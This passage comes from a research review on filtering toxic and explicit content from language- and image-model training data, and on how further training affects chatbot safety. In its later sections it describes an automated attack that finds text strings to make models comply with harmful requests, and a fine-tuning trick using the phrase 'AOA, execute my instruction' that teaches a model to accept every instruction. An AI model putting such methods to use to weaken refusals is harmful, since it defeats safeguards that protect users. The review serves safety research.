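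Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two filters of the second type, two word lists and three toxicity classifiers. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each and counted mentions of people who have an entry in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries.

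| Mentions removed (%) | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
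| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The similarity filters removed far more sentences than the others, but they were poor at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The OpenWebText version removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones. Sentences that the other filters judged harmful were therefore more likely than average to survive.

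This seems to conflict with Luccioni and Viviano's finding that sexual terms are much rarer on pages that resemble Wikipedia, but the two studies looked at different text. Sentences about people with a Wikidata entry exclude most pornographic spam, which is the kind of text a style filter removes best. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) proposed using a language model to identify text to remove rather than text to keep.

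Classifiers that rate general quality can also mistake an unpleasant subject for bad writing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small set of pages chosen to be hard for such classifiers, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two widely used open classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. The set also contains other kinds of difficult pages, so these scores don't show how each classifier handled the taboo ones.

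### Trained classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so in principle it can tell a sex scene from a clinic's leaflet, or a slur from a discussion of one, but how well it does this depends a lot on the labels. The WanJuan-CC team trained their toxicity classifier on comments with six labels, including "obscene", "threat" and "identity hate", and merged all six into "toxic", so a friendly obscenity counts the same as a threat.

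Classifiers also disagree. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Both classifiers removed mentions of Western women at least three times as often as mentions of Western men. Part of this difference comes from the filters removing content their users want removed, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed.

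In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) needed a toxicity filter for public-domain books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing classifier gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and put too much weight on words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would have made errors too, because "bitch" in one newspaper collection always meant a female animal.

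The researchers therefore built their own classifier, Celadon, which scores text from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice. A text that objectively mentions a stereotype scores 0, so a page that quotes an insult to criticise it should pass. Sexually explicit fiction should also pass unless it is prejudiced or violent, because Celadon has no category for sexual content. Its training labels came from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model, whose ratings the researchers had checked against human ratings of only 15 passages. The model was very sensitive to any description of violence. The team planned to add warnings to mildly toxic texts and rewrite the most toxic ones.

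*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes classifiers trained partly on the same labels. The developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. A fixed percentage makes the amount of discarded text predictable, but it removes the same share from a language with little abusive text as from one with a lot.

The best recent evidence on slang comes from filters that screen prompts for image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared prompts in standard American English with versions in other dialects that kept the same meaning. One classifier for sexual content wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless standard prompts, 32.4% of those in African American English and 43.8% of those in Chicano English. The rate didn't rise for Indian English, and it fell for Jamaican English. The comparison isolates the effect of dialect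 much better than Dodge and colleagues could, although this classifier was not filtering training data.

### The 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared filters for training data with guardrails, programs that check a chatbot's messages while it is in use. They took 102,727 English web pages and extracted sentences that mention people's gender or regional origin. The four filters were C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from a research benchmark.

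Of the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, along with 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The researchers conclude that both filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. All three guardrails did flag mentions of transgender people and women more often, but among the filters the pattern comes almost entirely from C4's list. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged hardly anything.

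These percentages also don't show how much text about each group a filter would remove from a corpus, because they cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. A group could have a high percentage even if the filters flagged few of the sentences about it.

Two linguistics students on internships, a man and a woman, then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures can't be read as general error rates, because the researchers deliberately included more sentences on which the systems disagreed, where one system must be wrong. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, and two people can't represent the range of public opinion.

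In the audit, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, while all four filters passed an advertisement for webcam sex performers. The two students marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as goods, but wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, so that sex workers would remain visible. A filter is unlikely to class such advertisements correctly if the same two readers can class similar ones differently.

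C4's word list agreed moderately well with the guardrails MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but the other filters agreed with them only weakly. A guardrail may therefore block much of the sexual text that a word list would have removed from the corpus.

### What developers chose

Meta decided against heavy filtering for its 2023 model. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that toxic text may make a base model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that keeping it lowers the risk of accidentally filtering out some demographic groups. The paper reports that Llama 2 did not beat other models on toxicity tests, perhaps because of the light filtering, and says anyone deploying the base model should add safeguards. Soldaini and colleagues note that Meta did avoid using its own users' data.

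Arnett and colleagues report that Meta removed pages from Llama 3's training data if their web addresses were on blocklists. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta detected toxic text but did not remove it. Both accounts can be right, since a developer can remove adult sites and still keep abusive language from other sites.

In its report on Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, Reflection says it filtered "not safe for work" content out of the corpus. The description of this step doesn't define the term, explain the method or give the share removed, so readers can't tell whether Beam trained on erotic novels or sex education. The report does give detailed figures for other filters, such as a quality classifier that cut the English web text from 14.9 to 6.7 trillion tokens. Reflection plans to add detection for individual harms.

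Developers often describe their data filtering only briefly. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release the code needed to repeat their filtering. The survey lists ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, whose reports don't mention filtering for harm, although the developers may still have done it.

### For and against broad removal

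The basic argument for removal, made in *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024), is that a model can't learn from what it never sees. The paper adds that a model that produces abuse is unsuitable for business. Arnett and colleagues argue that safety has to start with the data for models anyone can download, because developers can't put a guardrail between these models and their users, and because others quickly undid the safeguards of Llama 3.1.

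Critics reply that filtering also removes knowledge and some people's perspectives. Dodge and colleagues argue that a model trained on a filtered corpus will work poorly on text by and about minorities, for example when translating it. They found in an audit that filtering had removed such text from C4, but they did not train models to measure the effect. Meta's point about detecting hate speech is similar, since a model that has read little abuse may be worse at recognising it.

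In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability just as much as document filtering and did less damage to other abilities. A developer might likewise cut the explicit passages from a novel and keep the rest. Sexual content may be harder to filter this way, because the same words can appear in erotica, health advice or abuse, whereas medicine has a fairly distinctive vocabulary. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can still work despite labelling errors if the model has enough training. That is less reassuring when most of the wrongly removed text comes from one dialect or group.

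The case for removal is strongest for dedicated pornography sites. A list of web addresses can filter them out while apparently losing little of value, if someone checks it for large sites listed by mistake. Deleting whole pages because they contain a single listed word is much harder to defend, because it discards a lot of harmless writing and still leaves hateful pages that avoid the listed words. Whether to remove abusive text from ordinary sites and forums depends on how much its removal changes what a model writes and recognises, which an audit of filters can't measure.

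## Experiments that vary the share of toxic or explicit data from the start

Researchers can measure the effect of toxic data directly by training the same model from scratch several times, on corpora that differ only in how much toxic text they contain. Each run is expensive, so they have mostly used small models. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to test common choices about data, including toxicity filters.

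One set of tests used C4 without its usual word-list filter. Perspective API scored every document for toxicity from 0 to 1, and researchers removed those above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. Heavy toxicity filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every test set. Accuracy on ordinary questions tended to fall as the toxicity filter became stricter.

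| Documents removed from C4 | Share of data left | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |

Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have lost accuracy just because they had less text to learn from. That can't easily explain the last row, where the score rose even though the filter removed 8% of the data. But the team could afford to train each version only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

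The researchers also removed one source at a time from the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources. Removing the social-media part barely changed how much toxic text the model wrote (+0.4 on their scale) or how well it recognised toxicity (+0.1). Removing books reduced toxic output the most (−6.2), followed by a collection of web pages linked from Reddit (−5.2). This doesn't show that social media is harmless, because it made up only 1.2% of the data, against 6.9% for books. Even if it contributed as much toxicity per token as books, removing it would lower the score by only about 1 point, which a single run can't reliably detect. The makers of the Pile had also left out some possible sources for being too toxic or explicit.

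Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should use pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxicity and rely on later methods to reduce toxic output. They did not test whether those later methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used a constant amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from the anonymous forum 4chan, taken from its "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racist and other hateful talk. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total training text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

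The amount of C4 stayed constant, so any harm from the 4chan text could not be due to a loss of clean text. However, Mendu and colleagues' audit classed 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic, so even the 0% version contained some toxic text, and the experiment compares smaller amounts with larger ones.

Without treatment to reduce toxicity, the models wrote more toxic text as the 4chan share of their training data rose to 20%, as expected. They also became steadily better at detecting toxicity, as in the 2023 study. Surprisingly, after treatment, the models trained on more 4chan data were, up to a point, less toxic than the model trained on none.

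### Entanglement and probes

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. Many concepts, or features, seem to correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activations. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. The paper measures this overlap as entanglement, which is the largest absolute cosine between one feature's direction and that of any other:

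entanglement of feature *i* = the largest value of |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*| over all other features *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way.

Entanglement matters because changing one feature also changes any feature that overlaps with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for religion. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also push them 8 units away from religion, and the model might write worse about religion in general. With a cosine of 0.3, they would move only 3 units away from religion.

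The team first studied entanglement in a toy model with a four-dimensional internal state. The model learned sequences from three random processes with four symbols each, so it had 12 features to represent. When 12 directions share four dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The average entanglement was about 0.8. When one process supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than average, and adding data from that process reduced their entanglement towards the average. The researchers inferred that a concept rare in the training data, as toxicity is in C4, may get a poorly separated direction.

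For the language models, the researchers used probes instead of measuring entanglement. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, here whether a text is toxic, from a model's activations. They trained one on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, using 8,960 texts labelled by people. On average, probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. The gain was clearer among the best heads.

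A more accurate probe shows that toxic and harmless texts are easier to separate, but not that the toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts. The link from the toy model to the real one is therefore still a hypothesis. The comparison also used the model trained on 25% toxic data, although the models trained on 10% responded better to treatment.

### What happened after treatment

The main treatment was activation steering, which uses probes to find the attention heads that best separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations of the top 30 heads away from toxicity as the model writes each token. The researchers tried three steering strengths. They also tried a written instruction to avoid toxic content, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

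They tested the models by having them continue 3,000 openings from each of two datasets. Toxigen contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains the beginnings of web texts. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic. The last two columns give the language-modelling loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

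| Treatment | Toxigen, 0% 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
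| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The DPO result matters most for chatbots, because developers commonly use this kind of training and seldom steer activations in a product. DPO cut the Toxigen score of the model trained with 10% 4chan data by 22 points but barely changed the score of the model trained without it. Supervised fine-tuning did little more than cancel the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had caused. It left the two models 1.7 points apart on Toxigen, a difference too small to mean much with two training runs per version.

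Steering looks less impressive once its side effects are included. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is roughly the difference between choosing the next token from 14 equally likely options and choosing from 25. The same steering strength raised the loss of the model without 4chan data much less, so a fair comparison has to match the two models on loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering of the 10% model gave a toxicity score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, nearly the same trade-off as strong steering of the model without 4chan data, which gave 13.3 at 2.88. On Toxigen, the 10% model keeps a large advantage at matched loss, but Toxigen is the less independent test because the probes were also trained on it.

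Toxicity under steering rose again once the share of 4chan data passed 10%, though it stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan data. After DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15% (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment, and that it may differ for other models.

### How far the 4chan result reaches

The models were very small by current standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, they scored between 31% and 33%, where guessing would give 25%. Larger models have more internal dimensions, so their features may be less crowded and the benefit of extra toxic data may shrink. They are also trained on far more text. The 10% model was trained on roughly 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan, which would be less than 0.04% of a six-trillion-token corpus like the one for Olmo 3. If learning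 the concept takes a certain number of examples, a large filtered corpus may already contain enough, but if it takes a certain proportion, the result might carry over. The experiment varied the number and proportion together, so its results can't show which matters.

Perspective API was the only tool used to score the outputs. It was trained on comments from online forums to detect things like profanity, insults and threats. A treated model that expressed contempt politely might therefore get a good score. Ratings from human readers or a second classifier would have made the result much more convincing, particularly for Toxigen, which includes a lot of hate without slurs.

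A low toxicity score is also weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested this somewhat more directly with an automated attack that searches for a string of text that will get a model to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean-data model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's general writing ability, which may have made it less able to produce a harmful answer.

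Toxicity and refusal can even move in opposite directions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* used DPO with UltraFeedback, the same preference dataset that Li and colleagues used, on another small Olmo model, and DPO lowered the share of harmful requests that the models refused. The experiment started with six copies of a model trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy was then trained on a different final 500 million tokens before identical fine-tuning. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers.

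After fine-tuning, the two copies refused about equally often. DPO then reduced refusals by an average of 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. The benefit depended on the safety text coming last. This is evidence that pretraining text can affect refusal in ways that don't show up in tests before DPO. But the finding concerns harmful text accompanied by criticism and added late in pretraining, so it doesn't support adding raw forum posts.

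Other research suggests that a model doesn't need more toxic training data to become easy to detoxify. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to three times less toxicity than methods such as DPO. Nobody seems to have compared this method directly with adding 4chan data, so it is unclear which would work better on the same model.

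### A dose-response experiment with images

Image generators offer a cleaner test for sexual content. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) started with 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators. The safety classifier LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe, in categories that included nudity, violence, weapons and hate. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on versions of the dataset with 0%, 1.2%, 5% and 9.6% unsafe images. They gave each trained model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures.

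| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 32.2% |

Unsafe output rises quickly at first and then levels off. The paper summarises this with a curve that pharmacologists use for the effect of a drug at different doses. If *p* is the percentage of unsafe training images, then

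unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*<sup>1.16</sup> ÷ (1.2<sup>1.16</sup> + *p*<sup>1.16</sup>).

This curve reaches half of its maximum increase at 1.2%, the level in the unfiltered collection. Going from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one point. The curve has four adjustable parameters and the main experiment tested only four doses, so the close fit is weak evidence for this exact shape.

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 7.94 million images and 26.2% when mixed into one million. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller collection also repeated each unsafe image more often. To check whether this repetition explained the difference, the team doubled the training time for a model whose training data contained 0.6% unsafe images. Its unsafe output rose only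 from 18.4% to 18.8%, which supports the claim about proportion, although the check used a single training run.

The increase appeared only with adversarial prompts, so a person who asked for ordinary pictures would have noticed no difference between the models. The researchers also found that filtering caused no measurable loss in realism, match with the prompt or predicted human preference. Filtering thus seems to have almost no downside for images, unlike the toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested on text.

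### Why zero was not safe

The model trained with no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of prompts. In case LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images, the researchers kept only images that four classifiers all labeled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the collection, and trained again. Unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. When they used real photographs from the web instead of generated images, it rose to 23.1%.

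Some of the remaining unsafe output came from the text encoder, the language component that turns the prompt into numbers for the image model. The researchers did not train the encoder, so it had learned about sex and violence from other data. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts cut unsafe output to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues think the rest comes from the image model's ability to combine harmless elements. A model that has learned what skin, bodies and poses look like may be able to draw a nude person without having seen a picture of one.

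The size of this remainder depends on the definition of unsafe. For the same model, the four classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3%, and LlavaGuard's categories even include disasters. Earlier findings are consistent with some of the remainder being real. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still generate nudity, although its developers had retrained it on filtered images. *MACE* (2024) reported that version 2.1 produced only slightly less explicit content than version 1.4, which had no such filtering. These comparisons used released products, so other changes between versions could have affected the results.

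Later fine-tuning undid much of the benefit. The team trained each model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output rose for every model, and at full scale it rose most for the one with the cleanest pretraining data, by 8.7 points to 25.3%. That is almost exactly the rate of the 5% model before fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of everything, including the content described in the adversarial prompts. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

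### Why images and text may differ

In both experiments, untreated models produced more objectionable material when they had trained on more of it. The results seem to conflict because Li and colleagues then used what the model had learned about toxicity to suppress it, while the fine-tuning in *No Safe Dose* aimed only at more attractive images. Nobody has shown whether an image model trained on more nudity is easier to train not to generate it. Friedrich and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or similar methods, so the image results do not refute the 4chan result.

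Recognition is also more useful to a chatbot than to an image model. A chatbot has to interpret an insult to answer it, translate it or decline to repeat it, and the same network both reads and writes. In the image system, a separate encoder reads the prompt and a separate classifier can check the picture, so the image model itself has little need to recognize pornography.

The type of harm may matter even more than the medium. In the image experiment, sexual content and nudity responded most strongly to the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship to it. Nudity has a definite appearance that a model can learn from examples, whereas a picture is hateful largely because of its context. The 4chan board supplied mostly hostile political talk, so its effects are a poor guide to what erotica would do, even in text models.

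Evidence on whether later training erodes the effect of pretraining data is mixed for text too. *Alignment Pretraining* varied how much of the pretraining text described well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Fine-tuning the finished models on multiple-choice questions and Python code generally left their rates of misaligned answers unchanged. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, however, DPO removed a large share of the refusals. The behavior that later training rewards probably matters more than whether the model produces text or pictures.

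### Does low-quality data harm ability?

Keeping toxic text in the training data might make a model less capable in general. Li and colleagues saw little sign of this, but their models were so weak that the tests could easily have missed it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied a related question with low-quality web text. They compared models trained on all of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl with models trained on what five different filters left of it.

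For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions of the data continued to give better predictions than the unfiltered one. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample were the best at predicting separate collections of web and educational text. The models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. Apparently a large enough model can learn to treat junk as a separate kind of text, so that the junk does little damage to what the model learns from other text.

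Unfiltered text has an advantage partly because filtering leaves so little to train on. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, which the model had to read repeatedly. A developer with limited computing power can choose good text from a huge web crawl and has no such shortage, so filtering for quality still makes sense at present. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using a full 240-trillion-token crawl without filtering would become the better choice at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

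These results don't show that unfiltered text is safe, because the five filters selected text by criteria such as language, repetition and general quality, and the study measured neither toxicity nor refusal. The study does weaken one argument for removing abusive text, which is that it necessarily makes a large model less capable. Together with the losses that Longpre and colleagues found from toxicity filtering, the results suggest that removing such text may make a model slightly less capable, which a developer could reasonably accept for a safer model.

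Training on shuffled documents improved a model's predictions on average, but not for the first token of a document, where the model has no earlier text from which to infer what kind of document it is. A short opening such as PAGnol's "Bonjour je suis" is similarly ambiguous, so even a larger model that distinguishes explicit text from ordinary text very well might sometimes continue it with unwanted explicit text.

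### The missing experiment on adult text

No published experiment appears to have pretrained otherwise identical language models with and without text from adult sites. PAGnol comes closest, but Launay and colleagues replaced the whole corpus. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filter removed some explicit writing, but it also removed insults and threats, and their results don't separate the effects of each.

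The image results make it plausible that removing explicit text would reduce a model's ability to write it. They also suggest that some ability would remain, because a language model can combine what it learned about bodies and relationships from novels, medical pages and ordinary conversation. How much would remain is unknown. It is also unclear whether training on pornography makes a chatbot more likely to bring up sex unprompted after normal post-training, which matters more for most users.

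An experiment could test the effects of explicit data by copying the 4chan design. It would keep the ordinary text constant and add explicit fiction to the training data of one set of models and keyword-filled pages from pornographic sites to that of another, since the two may affect models quite differently. After giving all the models the same post-training, the researchers would need to measure how often each one wrote explicit text unprompted and how often it did so on request. They should also test answers to questions about sexual health, because a model that had become useless for those questions could still get a better toxicity score.

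## Experiments that train existing chatbots further on social-media text

Pretraining a new model for every version of a corpus costs too much for most researchers, so many train a finished model further, using either fine-tuning or continued pretraining (more next-token training on new text). A platform owner might do much the same to keep a chatbot up to date with new posts.

Early experiments of this kind used models without safety training. In 2019, Microsoft trained GPT-2 further on 147 million exchanges from Reddit to make DialoGPT, a conversational model. Microsoft released it without the code for generating replies, because some replies were offensive. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open base model with six billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The result, GPT-4chan,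 wrote fluent posts in the board's abusive style, and Kilcher let it post there. Both models easily picked up their forum's style, but these experiments can't show how such training affects refusals, because GPT-2 and GPT-J had never learned to refuse.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Almost any further training can make a finished chatbot refuse less, which complicates these experiments in a way that did not affect the early ones. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary instruction-following datasets could weaken refusals, and so could a few harmless examples of an assistant that accepts every instruction. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes the second method. Each request includes a phrase such as "AOA, execute my instruction", and each answer accepts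 the instruction. The model learns to agree to everything, including harmful requests.

A likely reason is that the assistant answers in every example in such a dataset and never refuses, so the training makes the model more likely to comply with requests.

If a chatbot refuses fewer requests after training on tweets, the tweets may not be the cause. Comparing it with the original model also counts any damage that training on other text would have done. A fair experiment therefore compares it with a control, a copy of the original model that gets the same amount of training on different text. The difference between the two copies is the effect of the tweets.

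### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, ran an experiment with such controls. "Brain rot" is slang for the dulling effect of too much trivial online content, and the researchers tested whether something similar happens to language models. They took a million public posts from Twitter (now X) from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways.

The first definition was based on engagement and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second definition, based on quality, GPT-4o mini labelled posts as junk if they were sensational, shallow or misleading, such as conspiracy theories and clickbait, and other posts as high quality if they were accurate or thoughtful. Three human annotators agreed with 76% of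 its labels. Each of the four sets contained about 1.2 million tokens.

The team trained four chat models for three passes over each set and over mixtures of junk and control posts. To restore the models' ability to follow instructions, they then fine-tuned each one on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The baseline models received only this fine-tuning.

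To measure safety, the researchers gave the models harmful instructions from AdvBench, a common test set. GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the maximum was 100. The scores are average ratings rather than attack success rates, so a score of 88.8 doesn't mean that a model complied with 88.8% of the requests.

| AdvBench risk score (lower is safer) | Baseline | Long, ignored posts (control) | Short, popular posts (junk) | High-quality posts (control) | Sensational or shallow posts (junk) |
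|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

For Llama 3 8B, the control posts raised the risk score by 6.6 points, and the short, popular posts raised it by another 20.8. Under the second definition, the control and junk posts raised it by almost the same amount. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, followed a similar pattern, but short, popular posts had much less effect on the other two. Averaged over the four models, the risk score was about 12 points higher with junk posts than with control posts under the first definition, and 1 point higher under the second.

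The offensiveness of the posts doesn't seem to explain the loss of safety. A classifier gave the sensational or shallow posts about three times the average toxicity score of their controls (0.054 against 0.017), while the short, popular posts scored less than twice as high as theirs (0.052 against 0.031). If toxic content were responsible, the sensational or shallow posts should have produced the larger difference in safety. However, average toxicity was low in all four sets, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training on an abusive forum.

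Scores did not rise steadily as junk posts replaced control posts. Llama's score stayed near 68 with up to 20% junk (short, popular posts), then jumped to about 89 at 50% and hardly changed after that. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 43.2 with no junk to 61.0 at 80%, but fell back to 44.4 at 100%. There is no obvious reason why going from 80% to 100% junk would make a model safer, so individual scores are probably quite noisy.

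### Short posts did more damage than popular ones

Xing and colleagues also tested the length and popularity of posts separately on Llama 3 8B. Each row in the table compares two sets of posts that differ in the listed way.

| Posts selected by | AdvBench risk, control | AdvBench risk, junk | Increase in risk | Drop in science-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 61.2 | 89.8 | 28.6 | 10.0 |
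| Popularity only | 64.8 | 71.2 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Both | 68.0 | 88.8 | 20.8 | 14.9 |

The loss of safety is linked far more to how short the posts are than to how popular they are. The paper's summary calls popularity the better indicator of brain rot, but that describes the results on science questions, where the models were asked to reason step by step.

It is unclear why training on short posts weakens refusals. It may teach the model to answer without reasoning first. After training on short, popular posts, most of Llama's wrong answers to the science questions included no reasoning. Another possibility is that short posts weaken safety training by giving the model much more practice at starting a text. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and a set of posts with fewer than 30 tokens each contains more than three times as many posts as a set with the same total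 number of tokens but over 100 in each post. Nobody has tested either explanation.

In a revised version of the paper, the researchers added two more controls for Llama, training one copy on ordinary web text from C4 and another on randomly chosen tweets, with the same number of tokens as before. The C4 copy scored 75.2 and the random-tweet one 83.1. Short, popular posts had raised the baseline score by 27.4 points, so ordinary web text did half as much damage and random tweets about four-fifths as much.

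These two controls are more relevant to a developer than the original one, because nobody would build a corpus only from long posts that everyone ignored. They suggest that choosing tweets over web text reduces safety somewhat, and that choosing viral tweets over random ones reduces it only a little more, but these differences are small enough to be noise. The random tweets did more damage than either the popular posts (71.2) or the ignored posts (64.8) in the test of popularity alone, which also mixed short and long posts. Unless moderately popular tweets do the most damage, differences of around 10 points can arise by chance. The 28.6-point effect of length is well above that, but the 6.4-point effect of popularity and the 7.9-point gap between random tweets and C4 are not.

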